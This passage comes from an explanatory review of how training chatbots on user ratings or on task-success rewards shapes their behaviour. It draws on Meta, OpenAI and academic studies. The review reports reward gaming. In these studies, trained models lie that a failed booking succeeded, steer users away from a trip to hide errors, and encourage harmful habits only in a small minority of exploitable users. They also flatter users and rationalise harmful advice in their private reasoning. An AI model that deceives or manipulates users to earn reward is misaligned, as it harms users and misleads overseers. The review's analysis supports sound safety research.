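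### What an informed user would have said

Suppose that the user could rate the conversation again after learning everything relevant, including consequences that appear only later. Call the original rating u and this informed rating v. For any behaviour b, which is 1 in conversations that contain it and 0 in the others, a small training step changes its frequency by roughly

η × Cov(u, b) = η × Cov(v, b) + η × Cov(u − v, b).

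The v term is the part of the change that informed users would want, and the u − v term is the part that comes from what users don't know when they rate.

In the flight example, the four ratings at the end of the conversation (u) were 4, 5, 2 and 3, and the false claim received the 5. After the trip to the airport, its rating fell to 1 and the others stayed the same; these are the informed ratings (v). For the false claim, Cov(v, b) is −0.375 and Cov(u − v, b) is +0.75, so Cov(u, b) is +0.375. Training on the immediate ratings therefore makes the false claim more common, at the same rate that training on the informed ratings would make it less common.

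Companies rarely have anything like v. But for most of the behaviours that satisfaction training has produced, it isn't hard to guess whether users would still give a high rating if they knew the truth.

### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's chatbot from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for P[Love], the predicted chance of a heart. Meta then assigned users to the three versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each.

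| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, the 28% gain is only about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The published 95% interval for the gain is roughly 19% to 37%, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The interval for the moderate version is just under 1% to 19%.

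The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Replies did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people presumably want warmth and would still want it if they knew how the reply was produced. Han and colleagues also found that new users whose first-day heart ratio was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that hearts measure more than a passing reaction.

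Training also taught the chatbot to say goodbye before the user had finished the conversation. People often put a heart on the message that closes a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version repeatedly wished them well and said goodbye. Both trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

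None of this depended on deceiving anyone. P[Love] had learned that farewells and hearts go together, but not when a farewell is welcome, so the training target predicted users' ratings poorly. Better prediction could fix that problem, which is separate from u − v, but it would not fix everything. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. They also found that some replies with hearts were answers that users *perceived* as correct, and even a perfect predictor of hearts would reward those. P[Love] also gave low scores to some proper refusals of unsafe requests, since people seldom put a heart on a refusal.

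Han and colleagues write that training raised hearts by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety. This overstates the result, because the version with the 28% gain lost 16% of its helpfulness score. That score comes from a model of annotators' preferences, and the training was meant to follow users where they differ from annotators. But a chatbot that says goodbye to someone who has just said hello has probably got worse by the user's standards too.

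### Thumbs in a product built to engage

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the models behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with for company and entertainment on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences. The team also experimented with predictors for five user signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user continued within ten minutes. Although the team had an especially strong reason to train on user signals, because its product exists to keep people talking, it concluded that these predictors were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning.

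Users often don't react to a clarifying question and save their thumbs-up for the concrete answer that follows, so a predictor trained on those reactions favours a verbose answer over a question. Thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common, so training on them encourages flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor can predict reactions well by recognising the use without judging the reply. It also gives too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns.

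Meta's training optimized one reply at a time. Rewarding whole conversations should reduce the bias against clarifying questions, but it should still leave an incentive to end on a compliment, especially if the user gives the rating right after reading it.

Nie and colleagues give no figures for these biases and don't report training a model directly on thumbs-ups. Their account is still worth taking seriously because they had a strong commercial incentive to use the signal. They did keep two of the predictors, for thumbs-up and for continued conversation, to help select good replies as training examples. They expected this to limit how far the model could exploit a predictor's mistakes.

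The team also had in mind the recent failure of its model's twelfth version. The reward model scored that version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, an unusually high share, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. When real users tried the twelfth version, the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%, and the team found that the model was using too many emojis. The reward came mainly from annotators' choices, so training can over-optimise for annotators' approval as well as for users' thumbs ratings.

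It is easy to attribute too many of a model's habits to the reward. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues hid every emoji from the reward model, so that no reply could gain or lose points for using them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training, because the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Some habits that appear during satisfaction training may have similar causes.

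### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known production failure was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI considers the update's new thumbs-based reward a useful signal in many cases, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift. In its earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous" to too much focus on short-term feedback. It planned to weight long-term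 satisfaction heavily instead, which would bring the reward closer to the informed rating v.

It is unclear how much of the damage came from the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its posts don't compare results with and without the new reward.

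The episode gives clearer evidence about testing. Before the release, a small group of users tried the update, and the results looked good. OpenAI's usual measures in such trials include thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery at that stage and decided to trust the users. It was relying on thumbs ratings both to train and to test the model. If training teaches a model to flatter people for thumbs-ups, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that counts them.

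Flattery is hard to classify as either something users value or a problem they can't see. Users can see the flattery itself, and some would like it even if they knew why the assistant produced it. Encouraging an impulsive decision is easier to classify, because users rate the response before they experience the harm.

### Lying about a booking

Chatbots that only talk have fewer hidden failures to lie about than assistants that act out of the user's sight. Williams and colleagues studied such hidden actions, among other things, by training models on the reactions of simulated users in simulated conversations. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in almost all of the conversations before the new training.

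They trained with an iterated version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not comparisons between answers.

1. The current model holds a large number of conversations with simulated users.
2. Another language model gives feedback on each of the assistant's messages, in the role of the user. The conversation's score is the sum.
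3. The program keeps the conversations with the highest and lowest scores and discards the rest. In most runs the selected fraction was one sixteenth.
4. KTO makes the assistant's messages in the high-scoring conversations more likely and those in the low-scoring conversations less likely.
5. The new model starts the next round. Training stops when the score no longer rises.

Williams and colleagues did this in four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations between them.

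| Setting | Length in turns | What the simulated users reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a habit they want to keep, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | 2 | Not hearing about an error | To lie about the booking, or to steer the user away from it |
| Advice on an action | 2 | Conversations in which they took a harmful step and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
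| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with their opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In the booking setting, as in the flight example, the user doesn't see the tool fail and tends to react badly when the assistant admits it. The error message also rules out certain suggestions afterwards, so the assistant has fewer helpful things to say than a real assistant might.

The trained model learned three ways to avoid the bad reaction. It often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. At other times it carried on as if it had never called the tool and asked for more information. Only the false claim is an outright lie, but all three hide the failed booking from the user, who would probably take back the high rating in every case if they knew about the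 error.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with training. This surprised the researchers, because KTO can only strengthen what the model happens to produce, and the starting model rarely did anything wrong. Apparently, small variations in well-behaved answers were enough to start the process. The same training made Gemma-2 models significantly worse, including one with 27 billion parameters, although the researchers spent less time tuning the training for those models.

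### Singling out the vulnerable

Real users are unlikely to all reward bad advice, particularly in therapy conversations, where many would prefer a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided these users into "gameable" ones, who gave good ratings when the model encouraged their harmful habits, and others who did not. The model could see a short profile of each user, much as a deployed assistant might have notes from earlier conversations. One profile describes a 49-year-old IT manager with newly diagnosed high blood pressure who wonders whether it is too late to stop smoking and is highly influenced by advice from perceived authorities.

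Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Treating the groups differently earns the most reward because only the gameable users rate encouragement above appropriate advice. The model learned to do this even when the profiles didn't explicitly describe users as gullible, as long as something in them distinguished the two groups.

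Average test scores are a poor way to find this kind of harm. On two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data, because the test scores improved but the model still encouraged harmful habits.

The researchers also let a model trained with 10% gameable users reason in private before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes misreading the profile to do so. Anyone checking its reasoning for an admission of bad intent would usually find concern for the user instead.

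### The filter that stopped the lies

One remedy is to filter the conversations before training on them. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove those in which the assistant had behaved harmfully, regardless of how the user reacted. They tried four variants, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no variant was clearly best.

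In the booking setting, the filter did stop the model from learning to claim false successes. But the model then learned to talk users out of booking. A false confirmation is comparatively easy for a judge to recognize, while a remark about the weather could pass for thoughtful advice. The filtered model may be the more troublesome of the two in practice, because a traveller will eventually discover that a ticket doesn't exist but may never learn that the assistant discouraged a trip to hide an error. (Changing what the user asks for in this way is a form of goal steering.)

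The filter failed in a different way on therapy talk and political questions. The judge could recognise harmful conversations and removed many of them, but the model learned from the borderline ones that remained. Each round of training favoured the highest-rated borderline answers, and eventually the model produced plainly harmful ones.

### How far the simulations carry over

Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users. They chose situations in which gaming would raise ratings and wrote the prompts that made these users reward it, and they concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of exploitable users is enough to teach gaming, as the 2% result suggests. The booking setting hardly needs this argument, because no user can see a hidden tool call, so even careful users can be misled. The incentive to lie is therefore quite general, but the study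 doesn't show how quickly a model would learn to act on it from real feedback, which is noisier and much rarer.

The conversations were also very short. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. They predict that better methods will make manipulation more effective over long conversations. The models, Llama 3 and Gemma-2, date from 2024.

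Simulated conversations may become less like real ones as they get longer. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares models' conversations with people to their conversations with simulated users. The model was more sycophantic than the people it talked to, but simulated users were more sycophantic than the model from the outset. Simulated users also kept seeking a personal relationship at a steady, high level however the model responded, and the model gradually disengaged. With people, each side's relationship-seeking increased the other's. These findings concern how users talk rather than how they rate, but they suggest that a ten-turn version of the booking experiment might represent real customers less well than the two-turn version does.

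The best-known evidence from real people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train a model on people's preferences. Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each of a model's answers was right, and compared the judgements with known answers. They did this for the model before and after RLHF. The training made the model more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right, called the false positive rate, rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems.

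Williams and colleagues cited this study as support for their own results. They reasoned that an anonymous evaluator should be harder to game than a user, because the model knows nothing about the evaluator that it could exploit. But one of them, Micah Carroll, later checked the study's code with Chandna and Fluri. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim.

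In a blog post of the same title, they say they don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They object to the evidence that ordinary training had produced this result by accident. They reran only one experiment, so the others may still hold up. Until someone reruns those, the claim that satisfaction training teaches a model to hide its errors rests mainly on experiments with simulated users, while the evidence that it makes a model warmer and more flattering comes from products used by millions of people.

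## Which behaviours does an outcome reward teach?

An outcome reward reinforces behaviour that makes success more likely, at any point in the conversation. It doesn't consistently encourage or discourage behaviour that has no effect on the result, however much users value it. In experiments with simulated users, outcome rewards have raised task success considerably. The larger studies with real people are harder to interpret, because their rewards included more than the outcome.

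### Why a final score can reward an early question

Suppose a user asks for a program but leaves out an important detail. An assistant that guesses succeeds with probability p, and one that asks first succeeds with probability q. If success earns 1 and failure 0, p and q are also the average rewards for guessing and asking. When q is higher than p, training makes the assistant more likely to ask. If the user has already given the detail, q is about equal to p, and training doesn't favour asking. The developer therefore doesn't have to decide in advance when a question is useful.

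*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ColBench, a set of tasks in which asking questions helps a great deal. In the programming tasks, the assistant gets a vague description of a Python function, such as one that summarises the events and interactions in a character's life. It has up to ten rounds to ask a simulated user for details, such as the format of the interaction log. The simulated user can see a reference solution and explains it in words without writing code. At the end, the assistant gets a reward of 1 or 0, depending on the results of ten hidden unit tests.

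GPT-4o solved 16.2% of these tasks when it had to answer immediately and 40.4% when it could ask questions first. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, went from 6.9% to 22.4%. Neither model had trained on the tasks, so these are gains that an outcome reward could reinforce from the start of training.

### Training on pass or fail

Zhao and colleagues measured how much a pure pass-or-fail reward adds in customer service. They first trained each model to imitate about 2,000 synthetic conversations that involved tool use, then trained it on MUA-RL's reward of 1 or 0. For the largest model, Qwen3-32B, they also tested each stage alone. The table gives success rates in percent on τ²-bench and on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls.

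| Qwen3-32B | Retail | Airline | Telecom | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 50.2 | 23.5 | 24.8 | 19.6 |
| Imitation only | 58.2 | 31.1 | 19.3 | 26.0 |
| Outcome reward only | 61.6 | 41.0 | 28.1 | 19.3 |
| Both | 67.3 | 45.4 | 28.3 | 28.4 |

The outcome reward alone raised success by 11.4 points in retail and 17.5 in airline. Both domains are close to the training tasks, since the model was trained on the original τ-bench, and τ²-bench keeps the same domains with revised tools and rules. The gain was 3.3 points in telecom, which was new to the model, and there was no gain on BFCL. The reward seems to have taught the model much more about tasks like those it was trained on than about using tools in general.

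As training went on, the agent more often succeeded on all eight attempts at a task and less often failed on all eight. Its messages didn't get longer. Episodes lengthened at first and then settled at an average of 21 to 23 turns. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to better-structured exchanges with the customer and the database.

### Recovering from mistakes

A score given only at the end doesn't penalise a mistake that the assistant later repairs. This encourages recovery, but it gives the assistant little reason to avoid the mistake.

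Models trained on single answers are poor at recovery. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, told such a model to try again after each wrong answer to a mathematics problem. In about 70% of the cases where it failed five times in a row, it gave the same answer all five times. If q(y) is the probability of answer y, two independent attempts match with probability

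Σ q(y)² ≥ exp(−H),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its answers. Training on single answers lowers H by concentrating the probability on one favourite. This helps when the favourite is right and causes repetition when it is wrong. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time, for instance, two independent attempts match at least 81% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then trained a model on episodes in which it could make several attempts and was told to "try again" after each wrong answer. Its multi-turn accuracy was up to 14% higher than with single-answer training. A program with the answer key gave this feedback, but real users can give it only if they notice that an answer is wrong.

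In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after multi-turn training to find the source of such gains. Their tasks covered programming, tool calls, database queries and a grid game called FrozenLake, with no simulated user. In programming and FrozenLake, where they could score individual steps reliably, they put both models in the same situation and sampled 16 next steps from each.

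The trained model's steps were better than the untrained model's in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the FrozenLake ones. Immediately after an error inserted by the researchers, the trained model's steps were better in 67.3% of the programming situations and 65.7% of the FrozenLake ones. Starting from such errors, it completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, against 22.9% for the untrained model. Its early steps were slightly worse than the untrained model's, but its advantage grew as an attempt went on.

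A model like this needs enough turns to correct itself. The next table shows the percentage of programming tasks that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in eight attempts when it could use only some of its usual ten turns.

| Share of the ten turns allowed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 56.8 |
| Outcome reward, full length | 31.5 | 54.5 | 60.8 | 66.5 |
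| Outcome reward, varied length | 45.5 | 59.8 | 64.6 | 66.8 |

When the model was allowed only a quarter of the turns, ordinary training left it worse than before. The last row shows Zhu and colleagues' remedy, BudgetMix, which varies the number of turns allowed during training and tells the model how many remain. An attempt that runs out of turns gets no reward, so the model has to get more right early on. BudgetMix removed the drop at a quarter of the turns without reducing performance at the full number.

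These results matter for conversations because the number of turns depends on the user's patience. Zhu and colleagues also point to actions that an agent can't undo, such as some financial transactions. An agent that has learned to make mistakes and fix them later is poorly suited to such actions.

### Dividing the credit among turns

When each episode gets only one score, the effect of a single turn is hard to detect. Suppose a good question raises the chance of success from 40% to 50%. Pass-or-fail scores vary so much that it takes about 200 episodes with the question and 200 without it for this difference to reach two standard errors. Those episodes also contain dozens of other choices, whose effects must be estimated from the same scores.

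An obvious remedy is to reward individual turns as well. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* tried this on τ-bench's airline tasks. The first design gave 0.3 points for a look-up, 1 point for exactly the right action and 0.1 for any other change to the database, with small penalties for errors and duplicate calls. Qwen3-30B-A3B's pass rate on the airline tests of τ²-bench fell from 58% to 54% after training with this design, while the best run with the outcome reward alone reached 68%.

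The turn rewards account for only part of the 14-point gap. The paper attributes 70% of it to a lower learning rate, which leaves about 4 points for the rewards. But a low learning rate slows training and shouldn't push a model below its starting point. The same rewards also took a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 63.8% to 57.3%. Long training may have contributed too, since an outcome-only run of 480 steps with plain GRPO also ended at 54%, while the run that reached 68% stopped after 60 steps. The turn rewards probably did some harm, but these runs differ in too many ways to say how much.

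The paper then recalibrated the rewards by measuring how strongly each kind of turn was associated with success. Look-ups were about equally common in successful and failed episodes, so their reward fell to zero. An agent needs them to do the task, but nearly every attempt includes them, so they don't explain why some attempts succeed and others fail. With the new rewards, the larger model succeeded in 69.5% of the 200 test conversations. That is three more successes than with the outcome reward alone, a difference well within the range of chance.

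Zhou and colleagues had more success with a critic, a second model that estimates how much each turn contributed to the result. They trained it in four steps on about 15,000 recorded programming conversations.

1. They pair two conversations about the same task, one with a higher final reward than the other.
2. The critic gives every turn a score A. Training pushes the total for the better conversation above the total for the worse one, by maximizing σ(β ΣA(better) − β ΣA(worse)). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability, and β sets how sharply.
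3. The critic sees the reference solution, which the assistant never does, so it can tell whether a question concerned a detail that mattered.
4. At each turn the assistant proposes 16 messages and the critic ranks them. Training makes messages from the top half more likely and those from the bottom half less likely.

All the methods in this table started from Llama-3.1-8B and drew on the same hidden unit tests.

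| Method | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
| Preferring better whole conversations | 34.4% |
| Critic without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| Critic with the reference solution | 40.4% |

The full method matched GPT-4o. It also helped in ColBench's web-design tasks, where the reward is the finished page's similarity to a reference page. The trained model's page was closer to the reference than GPT-4o's in 48.2% of cases, compared with 42.8% for a model trained on preferences between whole conversations. The critic needs a lot of data, and with only 3,000 conversations it did worse than the simpler method. Some of the gain may also come from better code rather than better questions, because success rates don't distinguish between the two.

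Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of spreading rewards over turns in *UserRL*. They trained models on five sets of tasks and tested them on eight, including travel planning, guessing games and customer service tasks from τ-bench. Most sets have a rule-based success check, but in one the assistant scores by changing the simulated user's opinion, so the average results don't describe outcome rewards alone.

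Rewarding each turn only for its own progress made training collapse. In a guessing game, a question that narrows down the possibilities earns nothing itself, even if it makes the next guess correct. The best method treated all turns in an episode alike and scored the whole episode by

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where rₜ is the progress made on turn t, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later progress. With this score, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.565 across the eight sets, against 0.508 when all progress counted equally. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 0.527 and 0.466. The discount didn't help everywhere. On the τ-bench tasks it improved the smaller model's success rate from 13% to 20%, but the larger model did slightly better without it.

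### Simulating the rest of the conversation

CollabLLM assigns credit by trying out possible futures. If h is the conversation so far, m a candidate reply, f a possible continuation and g the user's goal, the "multiturn-aware reward" is

MR(m) = E[R(h, m, f; g)],

where E is the average over simulated continuations f. These stop after a set number of turns to save computing, and Wu and colleagues found two a good compromise. The score for each conversation is

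R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity.

The task score compares the final result with a reference. The second term is a penalty that grows with the amount of text at a rate of λ, up to a maximum of 1. An LLM judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a Python library. The first candidate reply writes the function but adds steps the user didn't request, such as removing common words. The second asks how the user wants to split the text and handle errors. Both replies get an immediate task score of 0, because the first contains wrong code and the second contains none. After two or three simulated turns, the second scores clearly higher, because the user's answers lead to code that passes all the tests.

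Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the same model before training, with and without a prompt to ask questions. The results below are for one of their four training variants.

| | Untrained | Untrained, prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the goal text (BLEU, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
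| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity on documents (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper reports an average gain of 18.5% in task performance, but this is relative to low starting scores, and the gains over the prompted model are between 1.8 and 4 points. On document editing, interactivity rose by 30 points. If the terms in the reward count equally, as the formula suggests, most of the reward improvement on that task came from interactivity and little came from the task score.

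Wu and colleagues compared six rewards on document editing, but none of them combined simulated continuations with the task score alone. Their experiment supports looking ahead, but it doesn't show how much of CollabLLM's gains came from the task score.

The trained model also asked some unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. The interactivity term may be partly responsible, since it can reward a question that doesn't improve the result.

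### From simulated users to real ones

Participants in the CollabLLM user study wrote a blog post, personal statement or piece of creative writing over at least eight turns. Of those who worked with CollabLLM, 56.9% gave their document one of the top scores, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. Ratings of the untrained model fell as the conversation went on, while CollabLLM's rose. People also finished 15.6% faster with CollabLLM than with the prompted version, which one participant criticised for repeatedly asking the same questions. A similar complaint about CollabLLM was that it asked for information the user had already given. Participants judged their own documents, so the study is good evidence about satisfaction and time, but not about whether the documents would pass an independent check.

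An assistant that succeeds with simulated users doesn't always succeed with people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same small assistant several times, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model prompted to role-play a person, as in CollabLLM and MUA-RL. The researchers first trained another on messages that people had written in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

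Then 283 people compared the assistants. The one trained with the role-player won 50.6% (±4.2 points) of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no detectable improvement, even though its reward had risen during training. The assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58.1% (±3.8 points). On WildBench, a test built from real conversations, giving the role-player varied personas helped. Using a larger model helped for the realistic user but not for the role-player.

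The reward in this study came from two LLM judges, which were given the user's goal and scored the conversation from 0 to 10. The choice of simulated user might matter less if a success check replaced the judges. On WildBench, the assistants trained with the two kinds of user differed most in creative writing, role-play and editing, and did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that tasks with a correct answer depend more on problem-solving than on handling the user. But WildBench supplies the conversation up to the last reply, so it can't test whether an assistant would have asked the right questions earlier.

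Qian and colleagues found that people can be easier partners than simulated users. In a game where the assistant has to guess what the user is thinking of, their trained 8B model succeeded 78% of the time with people and 56% with GPT-4o as the user. People treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints, while GPT-4o usually said only yes, no or maybe. The researchers ran no matching test of the untrained model with people, so the result doesn't show how much training improved the model's success with them.

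### What a success check leaves unrewarded

As with ratings, the effect of a small training step on a behaviour depends on the behaviour's covariance with the reward. If polite and curt agents succeed equally often, the covariance is zero and training favours neither. If politeness uses up turns that the agent needs for the task, the covariance is negative and politeness declines. This decline is a separate problem from check gaming, because the agent may be doing the task well.

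Saving the user's time is the clearest example of a behaviour that designers have had to build into the reward. Liu and colleagues worried that a pass-or-fail reward would encourage blind trial and error, so they made a correct answer on turn t worth γᵗ, with γ below 1. They also subtracted a penalty for repetition, λ(1 − E/T), where E is the number of different answers given in T turns. CollabLLM's token penalty and UserRL's discount on later progress serve a similar purpose. UserRL's discount raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.453 to 0.652 on a measure that gives more weight to early progress.

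Reducing the reward with each turn discourages questions. If each turn multiplies the reward by γ, an extra question is worthwhile only if γq > p, where p and q are again the chances of success without and with the question. If guessing works 60% of the time and γ is 0.9, the question has to raise success above about 67%. A low γ can therefore bring back the guessing that multi-turn training was meant to correct. Qian and colleagues note that extra questions also have a drawback for users, who may accept a few clarifying questions but soon find repeated ones frustrating.

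Rewarding success sometimes also shortens conversations. In one flight-cancellation task, the τ-bench calibration paper's agent took 56 turns before training, repeatedly summarising the same information, and failed because it gave its tools the wrong reservation and route. After training, it used the right ones and finished in 28 turns. This example was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show what typically happens. An outcome reward can be relied on to reduce long-windedness only where long-windedness makes failure more likely.

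It's unclear whether an outcome reward teaches agents to explain things to customers. Zhao and colleagues trained agents without τ-bench's check on the information given to the customer. The agents still improved on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks, which include such a check, so they clearly hadn't stopped informing customers altogether. But the check covers only specific facts, not whether the customer understood, for instance, why the airline refused a refund.

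The evidence on courtesy is indirect. The wording of Zhao and colleagues' largest model became steadily more repetitive during training, which they interpret as the model relying on tools instead of varied language. This shows that style can drift when the reward doesn't cover it, although repetitive wording isn't rude. By contrast, Suh and colleagues' assistant, trained with judges and the realistic simulated user, improved most in neutrality, detail and clarity, and showed no significant change in numerical accuracy or correct code.

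A success check also gives the same score whether or not users learn anything. A student who submits the assistant's solution without understanding it passes the same tests as one who understands it. A developer could reward learning by testing users afterwards without the assistant, but none of the success checks in these experiments does this.

None of them gives credit for admitting failure either. As in the flight example, a false claim of success and an honest admission both score 0. Training may still favour the false claim, because successful episodes usually end with the assistant announcing that it has finished, and training on them makes that announcement more likely. A failed tool call is evidence that the announcement would be false, but the reward gives the model no reason to act on it. Success rates can't show whether models then make more false claims.

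Zhao and colleagues report that their agents transferred customers to a human less and less often as training went on. The researchers take this as a sign of efficiency, and better agents should need less help. But the reward would also discourage transfers in cases the agent can't resolve. A transfer scores 0 unless the correct result is an unchanged database, so a stuck agent loses no reward by trying something else, even when the customer would be better off speaking to a person.

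## Which tasks have an outcome that can be checked, and how good are the checks?

The experiments that trained on outcomes used tasks with a built-in check, and researchers chose those tasks partly for that reason. Many requests that people bring to assistants have no such check. Whether outcome rewards can train an assistant for general use therefore depends on how many of these requests have a result that a program can recognise, and on how often the program is wrong.

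*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists what this training needs for agents that research questions on the web: a question, the correct answer and a reliable way of comparing it with the agent's. Nobody has to show the agent how to find the answer. Li and colleagues want rewards to be "cheap, stable, objective". Many requests have no correct answer, and others have one that a developer can't get cheaply.

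### From unit tests to matters of taste

Code is the easiest to check. Once a program has tests, a computer can run them on thousands of attempts, as ColBench does with ten hidden tests per function. Writing tests takes a programmer's time, so large collections usually reuse the ones that a software project already has. The attempts also take a fair amount of computation. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that work conversations in which its assistant Claude built an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median.

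When a question has a known answer, checking the model's answer against it takes little work, and most of the effort goes into collecting the questions. They have to be hard enough that the model can't answer from memory or with one search. Developers of research agents therefore often start from the answer. One method in the survey by Li and colleagues takes a simple question and repeatedly replaces the names in it with descriptions found on the web, so the agent needs more steps to reach the same answer. The correct answer is known from the start, but no user asked these questions. Answers about prices or availability also go out of date.

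Bookings, refunds and calendar entries leave a record that a program can compare with the correct one. The main difficulty is providing a copy of the system for the agent to practise on, since an airline would not want a half-trained agent to make thousands of real bookings. Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *OpenApps* that realistic clones of websites can need over 100 GB of memory per site. Their six apps, which include a calendar, a messenger and a shop, run on one processor in under 10 MB, but they are much simpler than the products people use.

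Some results are objective but arrive late and have many causes. If someone asks for help with a job application, a developer could in principle find out three months later whether they got a job. Suppose that 30% of job seekers find work in that time and that better advice raises this to 32%. The developer would need about 4,300 conversations with the better advice and 4,300 with ordinary advice for the difference to reach two standard errors, compared with about 200 of each for the ten-point difference in the earlier example of a good question. By the time the results arrive, the developer has probably replaced the model, and the people who write back may not be typical. Health advice has the same problems, and people often recover without any advice.

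Other results come quickly, but the developer can't see them. Someone who asks how to fix a dripping tap will know within the hour whether the advice worked. The developer can ask, and "Has it stopped dripping?" is a better question than "Were you satisfied?" because the user reports a fact instead of an opinion. The answer is close to an outcome reward, although it depends on the user replying and being able to tell whether the advice worked.

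Some requests have no outcome apart from the person's own judgement. A birthday poem succeeds if the people it is for like it, and an attempt to comfort someone succeeds if they feel better. In these cases there is no firmer measure than a rating, though an informed rating is better than an immediate one. Advice on what to want is even harder to check, because no later fact can show whether someone should have preferred a quieter career.

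### How much use falls in each class

Nobody seems to have sorted real conversations by whether a program could check the result. The closest thing is a classification by topic in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. The table assigns each of the paper's topics to the class that fits it best.

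| Kind of outcome | ChatGPT topics | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Code that can run against tests | Computer programming | 4% |
| Known answer | Seeking information, mathematics, data analysis | 27% |
| Recorded transaction | No separate topic | Unknown |
| Result that comes later or out of sight | Tutoring, how-to advice, health and fitness, creative ideas | 29% |
| The person's judgement | Writing, images and other media, self-expression | 33% |

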